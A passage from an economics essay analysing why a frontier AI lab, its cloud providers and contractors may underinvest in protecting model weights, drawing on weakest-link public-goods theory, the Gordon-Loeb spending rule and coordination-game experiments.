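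Unequal ratios of value to cost cause the shortfall, whatever the parties' sizes. If a lab and a contractor both had a ratio of 20, they would want the same level of security even if the lab were 250 times bigger. The joint ratio, total value over total cost, is an average of the individual ratios weighted by each party's cost, so it would also be 20.

*From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer 1985), a correction to a diagram in Hirshleifer's original article, shows the case of two unequal parties. The equilibrium is at the lower party's ceiling, and the efficient point is somewhere between the two ceilings. Within that range, one party can gain only at the other's expense. In the example, the best joint level is likewise between the two parties' levels, at 4.17 compared with 0.69 for the contractor and 4.61 for the lab. A lab able to dictate terms would ask for slightly too much because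 it doesn't bear its partners' costs. Raising everyone from 4.17 to 4.61 would cost the group $1.4 million more than it gained, a trivial loss compared with that from leaving everyone at 0.69.

Experiments support the general ranking. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* tested the prediction that free-riding should be least under a weakest link and greatest under best shot. When the subjects chose in turn, their behaviour strongly confirmed the theory for all three structures. They found it harder to choose simultaneously, through sealed bids.

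### Adding another holder

Varian also found that adding parties tends to make a total-effort system more reliable and a weakest-link system less reliable, if all the parties value security equally but have different costs. The party with the lowest cost determines security under total effort, while the party with the highest cost determines it under a weakest link. As the number of parties grows, the lowest cost is likely to fall and the highest to rise.

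The table gives the average chance of theft if every party values security at 100 and its cost is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 20.

| Number of parties | Total effort | Weakest link | Weakest link if a single owner chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 6.7% | 13.3% | 10% |
| 3 | 5% | 15% | 10% |
| 5 | 3.3% | 16.7% | 10% |
| 9 | 2% | 18% | 10% |

A single owner would respond to the average cost, which doesn't change much as parties join. The gap in the weakest-link case therefore comes entirely from the growing chance of including a party with unusually high costs. If all the parties had the same cost, their number would make no difference under a weakest link. Under total effort, identical parties would keep supplying the same total amount as their number grew, while the best amount would rise because more parties would benefit from each unit of effort.

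This effect is separate from the one in the earlier calculation with five holders, where each extra copy gave thieves another chance. A strict-minimum model leaves out those extra chances, but real chains have both problems.

Labs have been placing their weights with more companies. According to the news site AlgeriaTech, Anthropic's Claude models run on Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds, with further capacity linked to SpaceX. *CloakLM* explains that serving customers spreads a model more widely than training does because it uses rented chips and shared data centres in many places. The paper adds that the weights file stays unchanged through millions of requests, which gives a thief a stable target. Adding a fourth cloud cannot improve the secrecy of a lab's weights and may weaken it.

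The effect depends on the newcomer. Without the contractor, the lab and the cloud provider in the example both settle at 3.00 units of effort, which leaves a 5 per cent chance of theft. If a second provider with a value-to-cost ratio of 20 or more joins, nothing changes. If the second provider instead values the lab's security at $40 million, with the same cost of $5 million per unit, it will put in at most 2.08 units, and the chance of theft rises to 12.5 per cent. The first provider, which may never deal with the second, then cuts its own effort to 2.08 units as well, saving $4.6 million, because any effort above that level would be wasted.

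Cloud providers' real stakes vary considerably. InterCapital's *Meet the Father of Claude*, a profile on an investor website, reports that Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic and in April 2026 committed up to $25 billion more. Amazon presumably didn't invest for security reasons, but a provider that owns part of a lab bears part of its losses. If the cloud provider in the example owned a tenth of the lab, its stake would double to about 200 and its preferred effort would rise to 3.69 units. With the contractor removed, this would cut the chance of theft from 5 to 2.5 per cent.

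Payment for computing gives a provider a reason to protect a customer's model weights only to the extent that a theft would cost it the contract. InterCapital reports that Anthropic's contract with SpaceX is worth $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but SpaceX would have much less than that at stake if it expected Anthropic to need the capacity anyway, or to be unable to prove where a leak began.

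### Effort is not one number

No company has a single level of security effort. A cloud provider might have excellent guards but poor checks on its administrators, in which case it makes little sense to ask whether it is the weakest party. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that closing the labs' security gaps would take substantial investment in hardware, software, staff and facilities. Some improvements could come fairly quickly, but securing facilities and hardware supply chains would probably take years.

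The model still holds if one applies it separately to each route to the weights. On each route, the party with the lowest ratio for that kind of protection sets the limit, and that party may differ between routes. A cloud provider already has fences and guards for its other customers, so physical security costs it little extra. The lab may have the lowest ratio for staff vetting, where every new restriction slows its research. But the three companies would not match one another smoothly. If one of them needs three years to rebuild a facility, the others are matching a decision it made some time ago.

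The parties also have to guess at *P*. The same report found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, so they have no record from which to estimate how much a unit of effort improves security. Two companies with identical stakes may then behave differently, because one that thinks state hackers aren't interested in it will act like one with little to lose.

A more serious objection is that the strict minimum is too strong an assumption. Suppose instead that the lab, the cloud provider and the contractor each guard a separate copy, and that thefts of the copies are independent. Each party's effort then lowers the chance of a leak, whatever the others do. In the best equilibrium the lab puts in 3.59 units, far more than 0.69, and loses its copy only 3 per cent of the time. The cloud provider loses its copy 12 per cent of the time and the contractor 59 per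 cent. At least one copy leaks 65 per cent of the time, against 1.5 per cent if a single owner chose the effort levels. The contractor's small stake still accounts for most of the risk. It also somewhat reduces the other two parties' effort, because protecting one copy is worth less when another is likely to leak.

The result about identical parties is more fragile. Suppose three identical cloud providers hold separate copies with independent risks, and each again has a value of 100 and a cost of 5. In equilibrium, at least one copy leaks 15.9 per cent of the time, while a single owner would reduce that to 5.1 per cent. The gap arises because each provider ignores how much its own care benefits the other two. Under the strict minimum, each provider also ignored the costs the others would bear to match its care, and the two omissions cancelled out. Equal stakes would therefore remove the whole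 shortfall only if thieves always targeted the easiest copy. Otherwise, equal stakes would remove part of it.

### Paying the weakest party

In the example, the lab would gain $450 million and the contractor would lose $5 million if everyone moved to the best joint level. It seems absurd that they wouldn't strike a deal, especially since they already have a contract.

Caparrós and Finus (2016), in *Public Good Agreements under the Weakest-link Technology*, studied when such agreements last. Identical parties don't need one. If the parties are unequal and there are no side payments, any agreement that would raise security fails because the weakest party does better by staying out. With side payments, an agreement lasts if the parties who would lose by leaving would lose more than the others would gain by leaving. At least one agreement that leaves everyone better off meets this condition.

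The three parties in the example pass this test. If the lab left, the other two would agree on 2.70 units, and the lab would be $37.2 million worse off than if it stayed. The cloud provider would gain $2.4 million by leaving, since it prefers 3.00 units to 4.17, and the contractor would gain $5.0 million. The lab can therefore pay the other two $7.4 million to stay and still be almost $30 million better off than if it left.

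Caparrós and Finus find that agreements hold most easily when one party cares a great deal and the rest are clustered not far below the agreed level. A single very weak party makes agreement harder. In one numerical example, three parties with benefit parameters of 4, 5 and 5 can't sustain an agreement even with side payments, but adding a fourth with a parameter of 10 makes it hold, because that party gains enough to pay the others. This makes a supply chain built around one rich lab look promising. However, the gains from agreement are largest when the weakest party lags furthest behind, which also tends to be when agreement is hardest to sustain.

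Making security cheaper for the weak party can work better than giving it cash. While the contractor is the weakest link, the chance of theft equals the contractor's own *c*/*v*. If the lab halved the contractor's cost, for example by supplying managed laptops and hardware keys, the chance would fall from 50 to 25 per cent, and the lab would be $243 million better off before paying for the equipment. At a tenth of the original cost, the contractor would match the cloud provider, and further help to the contractor would have no effect. Barbieri and Malueg (2019), in *On the voluntary provision of “weakest‐link” public goods*, likewise find that lowering one party's costs benefits everyone, but warn that such transfers can be futile under some patterns of cost.

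The lab can also take away the contractor's login. On the island Brooks describes, if one of the two owners hardly cares about flooding, they can be better off in total when the other walls off its own land than when they build a common dyke of equal height. In the example, the lab and the cloud provider could reach a joint value of $1,020.6 million without the contractor, compared with $1,016.1 million for all three. Excluding the contractor is therefore worthwhile if the lab can replace its work for less than about $4.5 million extra. If the contractor can work just as well without access to the weights, the lab can remove that access without paying for a replacement.

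Naghizadeh and Liu (2015) prove in *A Tale of Two Mechanisms* that no payment scheme can guarantee the best level of effort, voluntary participation by all, and a budget that needs no outside money together in every security problem. This is because a party that leaves the scheme still benefits from the protection the others provide, so it won't pay much to stay.

One of their proofs assumes identical parties and a softened version of the weakest link, where *ρ* measures how close it comes to the strict minimum. Every scheme runs a deficit once the number of parties exceeds 2(*e*/2)^*ρ*, where *e* is about 2.718. That takes four parties at *ρ* = 2 and 44 at *ρ* = 10. The result therefore has little relevance to three or four companies in something close to a strict weakest link, and more to a lab with dozens of suppliers whose efforts partly make up for one another.

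It also depends on the leaver keeping its place in the system. A contractor that rejects the lab's terms can lose its access and its fee, which gives the lab a threat that Naghizadeh and Liu's parties don't have. The threat is much weaker against a cloud provider. A lab that has committed to spend over $100 billion with Amazon in ten years, as InterCapital reports Anthropic has, can't easily leave over a disagreement about administrator accounts, and it would need to find another provider with spare chips.

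A bigger obstacle to bargaining is that the parties don't know each other's costs. *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information* (Barbieri and Malueg, 2011) analyzes parties that each know their own cost of effort but only the range of everyone else's. Each party holds back a little because its effort may be wasted if another party turns out to have high costs. Even the best equilibrium among parties who start out alike is then inefficient, so Varian's reassuring result doesn't hold here either.

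In a simple special case of the model, average provision equals 1 minus the product of the number of parties and the average cost. With an average cost of 0.2, the model's distribution allows up to four parties. The right-hand column shows what the same parties would provide if they knew one another's costs.

| Number of parties | Average provision, costs hidden | Average provision, costs known |
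|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

Provision falls in both columns as the group grows, because a larger group is more likely to include someone with high costs. It falls much faster when costs are hidden. Four parties then achieve less than half of what they could if they knew each other's costs.

Communication helps if the parties can share enough detail. Barbieri and Malueg show that when each party can report its exact cost, honest reporting is an equilibrium and everyone does as well as if costs were public. When parties can report only whether their situation is broadly good or bad, honest reporting breaks down, presumably because each wants the others to expect it to spend a lot, and so to spend more themselves. Holders of model weights are closer to the second case. A cloud provider reading the public version of Anthropic's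 August 2026 report, which has redacted caveats, learns roughly that things are in decent shape.

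## Harm from theft that falls outside the supply chain

Even if the lab, the cloud provider and the contractor told one another everything and struck the best possible deal, they could still ignore *external harm*, meaning damage from a theft that falls on people outside the supply chain. In the running example, they would agree on 4.17 units of security each, which leaves thieves a 1.5 per cent chance of success. They would choose that level by weighing its cost against the $1,104 million that the three of them could lose. They would not count the losses of a bank that criminals broke into with the stolen model.

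### What a perfectly cooperating chain would choose

Let *V* be what the three companies would lose, *H* the external harm, and *C* the $17 million that each unit of joint security costs them. The companies choose ln(*V*/*C*) units. The best level for everyone, the public included, is

*x* = ln((*V* + *H*)/*C*)

If a theft would do $5,000 million of harm to the public, this comes to ln(6,104/17), or 5.88 units, and the chance of theft falls to 0.28 per cent.

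The companies would refuse to go that far. The extra 1.71 units would cost them $29 million and reduce their own expected losses by only $14 million, although the public's expected losses would fall by $63 million. The lab could pay the contractor to do more when the contractor was the obstacle, but the people who would gain here are scattered, mostly don't know they are at risk, and have no practical way to pool their money to pay three companies for better security.

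The cooperating companies accept (*V* + *H*)/*V* times the best level of risk, which is 5.5 times in this example. The cost *C* cancels out, so cheaper security would make the weights safer but leave that ratio unchanged. The table, in millions of dollars, shows what happens as the external harm grows.

| External harm | Best chance of theft | Cost of security at that level | Public's expected loss if the companies choose |
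|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.54% | 71 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 0.28% | 100 | 77 |
| 50,000 | 0.033% | 136 | 770 |
| 500,000 | 0.0034% | 175 | 7,700 |

In the bottom row, another $104 million of security would remove nearly all of a $7.7 billion expected loss, assuming that every $17 million removes 63 per cent of the remaining risk. Security against state hackers probably costs far more. Suppose the same 63 per cent reduction cost $1,500 million. The companies, with $1,104 million at stake, would then spend nothing on it, because even the first dollar would reduce their expected loss by less than a dollar. Also counting $5,000 million of external harm, it would be worth spending $2,100 million to cut the hackers' chance of success from certainty to 25 per cent. Counting external harm can therefore change whether anyone defends against a class of attacker at all. Anthropic's August risk report did put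 the most skilled state attackers out of scope, though the company may have been unable to stop them yet.

In the example, the contractor's small stake adds more to the public's expected loss than the companies' disregard for that loss does. If the three don't cooperate, thieves succeed half the time and the public's expected loss is $2,500 million. Cooperation cuts that to $77 million, and counting the public's losses as well cuts it to $14 million. It wouldn't help much if only the lab counted the public's losses, because the contractor would still stop at 0.69 units unless the lab paid it or took away its login.

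### Who would bear the harm

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes two kinds of misuse that mainly hurt people outside the supply chain. Several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Evidence has also grown that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in real cyberattacks. According to *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO* (Nolan, 2026), in April 2026 Anthropic held back Claude Mythos, the first model it publicly judged too risky for general release.

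Encryption is a newer example. Faisal reports that on 2 December 2026 the NSA warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems. Mehta adds that OpenAI and Anthropic had both developed software that can break some of the standards protecting financial systems and sensitive national security information. Someone who stole a lab's models might be able to repeat the discoveries and use them to read encrypted data. According to the NSA, adversaries are already collecting such data in the hope of decrypting it later. ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026) notes that US authorities said the threat was neither immediate nor widespread. But if a theft did lead to such decryption, most of the loss would fall on banks and governments, which have no say in a lab's security budget.

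None of this gives a dollar figure for *H*, which should count only the harm that a theft adds. If criminals could do nearly as much damage with a model that anyone can download, stealing a slightly better one adds little harm, no matter how dangerous the stolen model is.

### Do labs already have enough at stake?

One could reply that the public doesn't need to worry, because labs have every reason to protect their weights for their own sake. The argument has four premises:

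1. The weights are a lab's main asset.
2. A theft would destroy much of the lab's value.
3. The lab can afford to prevent it.
4. The protection that a lab would buy for itself is also enough for the public.

The first premise is partly right, since nobody would pay for Claude or ChatGPT without the models behind them. But investors are paying for much more than one set of weights. They valued Anthropic at around $380 billion in April 2026, by Nolan's account, and at roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading in November, according to the Associated Press. Anthropic replaced some of its models between those dates, so most of the increase must reflect what investors expect from later models, along with the staff, customers and computers needed to build and sell them. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), an analysis of the company's prospectus, puts Anthropic's commitments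 to buy computing at roughly $800 billion. A thief would get none of that capacity and would struggle to serve millions of customers without it.

The second premise is weaker, because the lab keeps its own copy and can continue selling access to it. How much it loses depends on the thief. A competitor that sold the same service for less could take much of its business. A criminal gang that used the model to break into hospitals would take hardly any, and an intelligence service might use it for years without the lab noticing. The thefts that harm the public most could therefore be among those that cost the lab the least.

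A model's commercial value also fades quickly. Mowshowitz says Anthropic's revenue grew by "only" 45 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, and connects the slowdown to a period when its models compared poorly with rivals'. If a few months of slightly worse models can slow growth that much, the theft of a year-old model threatens very little revenue. Suppose a newer model has cut the three companies' stakes in the old one to a fifth, or $221 million, while the external harm is still $5,000 million. The companies would then accept a 7.7 per cent chance of theft, although the best level is 0.33 per cent. External harm also falls once similar models become freely available or defenders fix the flaws that a model could exploit, but there is no reason to expect it to fall at the same speed.

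A lab can lose more from a theft than society does, because if a rival sells the stolen model cheaply, some of the lab's loss is a gain to the rival and its customers. If $600 million of the lab's $1,000 million loss is of this kind, society as a whole loses only $504 million plus the external harm. The companies would then spend too much on security if the external harm were below $600 million. (This ignores the longer-term damage if labs stop training expensive models because they expect to lose them.) Companies therefore underinvest only when the external harm exceeds the part of the lab's loss that others gain. That is easy to believe of a model that helps with biological weapons, but much less obvious for one that writes marketing copy.

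On the third premise, Anthropic has money. Mowshowitz reports that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand, before the listing brought in more. Delay would probably cost it more than the security measures themselves, since isolated networks and tighter limits on staff access could slow research. At the growth rate Mowshowitz gives, being one month behind would have cut about $2 billion from the $16.8 billion that Anthropic earned in one quarter. This estimate is crude because revenue depends on much besides the pace of research, but it suggests that a month's delay could cost more than many guards and hardware keys.

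A race makes the cost of delay look bigger to a lab than it is to society, because customers who leave for a faster rival are still served. If the fear of falling behind doubled the lab's cost per unit in the example from $10 million to $20 million, the cooperating companies would accept a 2.4 per cent chance of theft instead of 1.5 per cent. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's core business plan as using AI to speed up its own development, and says the company claims that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. He also concludes that Anthropic will slow the development of frontier models only as part of an industry-wide effort. A lab with these beliefs will consider any security measure that delays it by weeks very expensive. It might answer that falling behind would give the lead to a less careful lab, in which case the public would also bear part of the cost of delay.

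### Why the threat of lawsuits only goes so far

The fourth premise would hold if a lab had to pay for all the harm that followed a theft, because its own losses would then include everyone else's. But a company cannot pay more than it has, so harm beyond that point doesn't affect its decisions. If the three companies were liable for the whole $5,000 million and had $1,000 million left to pay with after a theft, they would act as though a theft cost them $2,104 million in total, and would accept a 0.81 per cent chance of one. Liability would close only about 38 per cent of the gap between the effort they would choose without it and the best level of effort.

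A lab can lose at most what it owns, and this limit is hard to reconcile with the second premise. If a theft destroys most of the lab's value, little remains for victims to claim, so the threat of a lawsuit adds little to the lab's caution. Victims can claim more from a lab that keeps most of its value, but that lab had less reason to prevent the theft in the first place.

Anthropic could pay for a disaster that cost tens of billions of dollars, whereas a small testing firm with a login might go bankrupt over one that cost ten million. Even Anthropic may be unable to pay for the worst cases. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports the company's warning in its prospectus that a catastrophic AI incident might be more than any single insurer, and potentially the whole insurance industry, could cover. The warning is about AI catastrophes in general, not only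 those caused by theft. Victims of a theft would also have to show that the attackers used the stolen model, and that the attack would have failed without it.

Labs may care about the public for reasons other than money. Anthropic gave up sales when it held back Mythos, and Mowshowitz expects its founders to keep control through a special class of share, which would limit how far outside shareholders could push it to maximise profit. If the companies in the example gave the public's losses a tenth of the weight of their own, they would reduce the chance of theft from 1.5 to 1.1 per cent. At half the weight, they would reduce it to 0.47 per cent. Mowshowitz is sceptical, and thinks Anthropic played down in the prospectus both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety.

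### The 37 per cent rule

The best-known rule for how much a company should spend on security comes from a model that Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb published in 2002. A company faces a chance *q* of a breach that would cost it *L*. If it spends *z* on security, the chance falls to *S*(*z*). It chooses *z* to maximise

(*q* − *S*(*z*))*L* − *z*

which is the expected loss it avoids, minus what it spends. Gordon and Loeb showed that for two broad classes of curve *S*, the best *z* is never more than *qL*/*e*, with *e* about 2.718. In other words, a company should spend at most about 37 per cent of its expected loss.

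The running example shows where such a number can come from. With no security a theft is certain, so the expected loss is what a party has at stake. A party with benefit-cost ratio *r* does best to spend ln(*r*)/*r* of that loss. This share peaks at 1/*e*, or 37 per cent, when *r* equals *e*. The lab, with a ratio of 100, spends 4.6 per cent of what it could lose, the cloud provider 15 per cent and the contractor 35 per cent. The contractor's low effort leaves everyone exposed, but the contractor is spending close to the maximum share of its own possible loss.

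The rule assumes that the company cares only about average losses, makes a single decision, and knows how much each dollar reduces the risk. It also assumes that the size of the loss is fixed, that security makes attacks less likely to succeed without changing how many there are, and that each further dollar achieves less than the one before. *Investing in Cybersecurity*, a 2016 paper by Gordon, Loeb and Lei Zhou, credits the mathematicians Marc Lelarge and Yuliy Baryshnikov with extending the rule to many more curves, and notes that Jan Willemson and Kjell Hausken found cases where it fails.

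The rule that security spending should not exceed 37 per cent of the expected loss could fail for model weights. Suppose a lab expects to lose $100 million and could remove the whole risk with an isolated network costing $60 million, while half the network would not reduce the risk at all. The lab should spend the $60 million, well above the 37 per cent limit. *Cybersecurity Investment Guidance* (Farrow and Szanton, 2016) relaxed other assumptions behind the rule, letting security reduce the size of a loss as well as its probability, and letting it divert attackers to other targets.

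In 2015 Gordon, Loeb and co-authors added external costs to their model. The most a company should spend for society's sake then becomes 37 per cent of the expected private and external losses combined. This assumes that the same spending prevents both, and that someone can put a figure on the external loss. Farrow and Szanton looked at legal cases to estimate how much of these external costs courts already make companies bear, since harm a company already pays for shouldn't be counted twice.

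The 37 per cent figure is a ceiling on spending and a poor guide to the best budget. In the example, including $5,000 million of external harm raises the ceiling for the three companies from $406 million to $2,246 million, but raises the best budget only from $71 million to $100 million. A regulator who required them to spend up to the ceiling would make them spend more than twenty times the best budget.

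### Spending and stated risks

According to Faisal, Anne Neuberger, the former deputy national security adviser, sees a mismatch between what labs say about risk and what they spend on cybersecurity. Anthropic describes the risks in strong terms. Its prospectus refers to "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and Nolan reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 per cent.

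Such a mismatch is to be expected from a company that describes external harm honestly and sets its budget by its own losses. Some invented numbers for a company worth $1.75 trillion show how wide the gap could be. If it faced a 5 per cent yearly chance of a theft that would wipe out a tenth of its value, its expected loss would be $8.75 billion a year, and the Gordon-Loeb ceiling would be $3.2 billion. If the same theft also did $1 trillion of harm to others, the ceiling would rise to $21.6 billion.

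But the mismatch has other possible explanations. Secure buildings and hardware take years to put in place, so a lab that had already decided to pay for them might not have spent much yet. Faisal notes that Anthropic says it is investing heavily to reach the higher standard. Most of the risks in Anthropic's prospectus also have little to do with theft. The company is worried about models that act harmfully on their own and paying customers who misuse them, and guarding the weights better would prevent neither. Anthropic's $131 billion shows only that it could afford to spend more. A proper test of Neuberger's criticism would compare a lab's spending on protecting its weights with the harm that theft in particular could do.

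## Coordination failure when each party doubts the others

A lab may also spend too little on security because it doubts that its partners will do their part. Isolated networks and extra guards are a poor investment if a careless cloud provider will lose the weights anyway. If the cloud provider thinks the same about the lab, both can end up with weak protection even though both wanted it to be strong. Economists call this a *coordination failure*, in which all the parties settle on low effort because each doubts the others, though all would be better off at high effort.

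### Why high effort is the risky choice

The three identical cloud providers show the problem most simply because their stakes are equal. Each has $100 million at stake and pays $5 million per unit of security. Any common level from 0 to their preferred 3 units is a Nash equilibrium. For example, if the other two are at 1 unit, a provider that goes higher wastes money, and one that goes lower saves less than it adds to its expected loss. The table gives one provider's expected value after paying for security, in millions of dollars.

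| Own effort | Lowest effort among the others: 3 | Lowest among the others: 1 | Lowest among the others: 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 80 | 48 | −15 |
| 1 | 58 | 58 | −5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A provider that goes from 1 unit to 3 gains $22 million if both of the others do the same, and loses $10 million if either stays at 1. Varian considers the highest equilibrium the likely outcome, but to reach it, each provider must take the risk that a partner will stay at 1. Economists call a provider's doubt about what its partners will do *strategic uncertainty*, and it can remain even if the provider knows everything about the attackers and the cost of security.

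With these numbers, it is worthwhile for the provider to go from 1 unit to 3 if there is at least a 31 per cent chance that all the others will be at 3. With one partner, that condition isn't demanding. If several partners decide independently, the provider has to be 56 per cent sure of each when there are two, and 94 per cent sure of each when there are nineteen.

Grossklags and colleagues also argue that a lapse becomes more likely as the number of parties grows. If each party independently has a 5 per cent chance of lapsing, the chance that at least one lapses is 14 per cent with three parties and 64 per cent with twenty. They conclude that in a large group the slightest rumour about one party can bring down the whole arrangement.

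With twenty providers, a small increase in doubt can cause a sudden collapse. If each has a 5 per cent chance of dropping to 1 unit, any one provider can expect the other nineteen all to stay at 3 units 38 per cent of the time, so it still does better at 3 units itself. At 6 per cent, that figure falls to 30.9 per cent, just below the 31.4 per cent needed to make 3 units the better choice. Every provider can work this out, so all twenty drop to 1 unit, and thieves' chance of success rises from 5 to 37 per cent.

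### Insurance that protects only the buyer

A party that doubts its partners may be able to limit its own losses instead. Grossklags and colleagues call this *self-insurance*, and their main example is keeping backups, which don't stop an intruder but make the damage cheaper to repair. In their model each party chooses a level of protection *e* and a level of insurance *s*, both between 0 and 1, and its expected costs are

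*pL*(1 − *s*)(1 − *e*ₘᵢₙ) + *be* + *cs*

Here *p* is the chance of an attack, *L* is the loss, *e*ₘᵢₙ is the lowest protection of any party, *b* is the price of full protection and *c* is the price of full insurance. Insurance works whatever the others do, while protection depends on all of them. If insurance costs less than the expected loss but more than protection, joint protection survives only if the lowest level is above

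(*pL* − *c*)/(*pL* − *b*)

Suppose the expected loss *pL* is $100 million, full protection costs $20 million and full insurance costs $40 million. The threshold protection level is then 0.75. At that level, each party pays $15 million for protection and still expects to lose $25 million, for a total equal to the price of insurance. If the parties expect one another to protect at any lower level, they all insure and stop protecting, although full joint protection would have cost them half as much. Cheaper insurance makes protection more fragile because it raises the threshold, which would be 0.94 if full insurance cost $25 million.

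Grossklags and colleagues see some benefit in self-insurance, such as keeping backups, because it gives each party an alternative when joint protection is unstable. That is reasonable for a company worried about losing its own data, but much less reassuring for model weights, because a backup can't make a stolen model secret again. The nearest equivalents for weights are commercial. A lab can replace its models so often that losing one matters less, and a cloud provider can negotiate a cap on what it owes after a breach. Both reduce the party's own loss but not the harm to outsiders, which increases if the party then spends less on protection.

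### Large groups, small groups and newcomers

van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, had seven groups of 14 to 16 people play a weakest-link game for ten rounds. In each round, every player chose a whole number from 1 to 7. A player earned 20 cents more for each point on the group's lowest number and 10 cents less for each point on their own. If everyone chose 7, each earned $1.30. If everyone chose 1, each earned 70 cents. Someone who chose 7 while another player chose 1 earned only 10 cents.

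No group's lowest number was ever above 4, and from the fourth round on it was 1 in all seven groups. Pairs who stayed together did far better, with 12 out of 14 reaching 7. The payoffs help explain the difference. A player who chooses 7 instead of 1 gains 60 cents if everyone else also chooses 7 and loses 60 cents if anyone chooses 1, so 7 is worth choosing only if there is at least a 50 per cent chance of full cooperation. That means being 50 per cent sure of one other person in a pair, but 95 per cent sure of each of the other fourteen in a group of fifteen.

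Weber's *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* combines these results with those of similar experiments. The table shows the groups' outcomes in the fifth round.

| Players | Number of groups | Lowest choice was 7 | Lowest choice was 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 | 5 | 0% | 100% |
| 9 | 2 | 0% | 100% |
| 14–16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

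Much of the decline occurs between groups of two players and groups of three. A lab that adds a second cloud provider goes from two parties to three, so even a short supply chain can have this problem. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, attributes the pattern to strategic uncertainty and notes that economists' traditional methods of ruling out some equilibria don't explain it.

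Many large organisations coordinate well outside the laboratory, and Weber suspected they could because they had started small. He tested this on groups of twelve students, using nearly the same payoffs. Five groups started at full size, and the lowest number fell to 1 in all of them. Twelve others started with two players and grew to twelve over 22 rounds, almost always by one person at a time. In nine of these groups, newcomers had seen the lowest number from every earlier round. In the other three, they had waited in another room and knew nothing about the group's past.

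Of the nine groups whose newcomers knew the history, three kept the lowest number at 7 up to twelve players, and two more kept it at 3 or above for at least two rounds at full size. The other four fell to 1. In all three groups whose newcomers did not know the history, the lowest number was 1 by the time the group had eight players, and at least six of the ten newcomers in each group chose less than 7 on their first turn. Growing slowly was therefore not enough on its own, and even with the history it failed almost half the time. The sample is also small. If each group counts as one observation, the advantage of the groups with a known history over those that started at full size is not significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

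Weber counted 34 falls in the lowest number, 24 of which coincided with an increase in the size of the group. One group came to expect a drop of one point with each arrival, and its members lowered their choices in advance. In a related experiment, Weber let a "manager" decide how quickly to add players. All four managers added players too fast at first. Two started again more slowly and reached twelve players with lowest numbers of 6 and 7. A lab that is short of computing capacity has a strong reason to sign several new providers at once, which would repeat the managers' mistake.

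### When losses depend on luck

Players in these games could calculate exactly what any set of choices would earn, but security spending only changes the odds of a loss. A careful company can still be breached, and a careless one can escape. Shafran (2010), in *Interdependent security experiments*, included this uncertainty in a game for 95 students. Each player received 30 cents a round and risked losing 24 cents. In the basic version, groups of seven decided at the same time whether to pay 4 cents each for protection. The chance of a loss was 40 per cent if nobody paid, 38 per cent for someone who paid alone, and 8 per cent if everybody paid.

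Everyone paying and nobody paying were both equilibria, with average earnings of 24.1 and 20.4 cents. Groups reached one or the other in only about 3 per cent of the first fifteen rounds. Shafran also compared two subsidies. One halved the price of protection for everybody. The other paid the full price for two members of a group of seven, in the hope that their protection would persuade the remaining five to buy their own. (Five real players took part, with odds set as if two others had already paid.)

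| Policy | Price to an unsubsidised or part-subsidised player | Number of other players who must pay before paying is worthwhile | Share of real players who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| No subsidy | 4 cents | 5 of 6 | 37% |
| Half the price for everyone | 2 cents | 3 of 6 | 63% |
| Full price for two players | 4 cents | 3 of 4, besides the two subsidised | 43% |

The half-price subsidy did more to get players to choose protection, probably because it made each player less dependent on the others. The full subsidy guaranteed that two players were protected, but the others still needed three of their four remaining partners to pay, and its effect on them was small enough to be chance. When the two fully subsidised players are counted, however, the policies cost about the same per decision to protect. The half-price subsidy produced 329 decisions to protect for $6.58, and the full subsidy produced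 312 for $6.00.

Players also reacted to bad luck. Those who had gone without protection were about 9 percentage points more likely to buy it after a loss. Those who had bought it seemed less likely to do so again after a loss, though that difference was not statistically significant. Players' choices did not measurably depend on whether buying would have been the better response to what the others had just done. Shafran then made the second option free and raised its chance of a loss so that expected earnings stayed the same. Groups reached an equilibrium in 10 of 100 rounds, and in only 4 of 100 when they went back to the original game. Companies that guard weights have even less evidence to learn from, because known thefts are rare and a theft may go unnoticed.

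Hess, Holt and Smith (2007), in *Coordination of strategic responses to security threats*, likewise found that coordination failures were pervasive when players decided simultaneously. Players invested together more often when each could prevent the largest single threat to itself by investing. By that logic, a lab that is mostly worried about its own staff has good reason to act whatever its partners do, and more reason than a lab that is mostly worried about a cloud provider's administrators.

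In *Predicted and Observed User Behavior in the Weakest-Link Security Game*, Grossklags, Christin and Chuang gave their players still less information. The players weren't told how many others there were, what the others had chosen, or that the lowest level of protection in the group applied to everyone. In this 2008 pilot, two pairs and one group of three chose their levels of protection and insurance over 150 five-second rounds, with an attack about once every three rounds.

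None of the three games settled into a predicted equilibrium. One pair ended up with strong protection but kept buying a lot of insurance, even though few attacks succeeded after round 50. In the group of three, one player relied on insurance almost from the start, briefly switched to protection around round 65, suffered a breach and switched back. Another never adjusted to the others' low protection. Seven people are too few to establish a general pattern, but they didn't know one another's precautions, which puts them closer to the position of real companies than players in the other experiments, who had clear payoff tables.

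### How groups reach the best outcome

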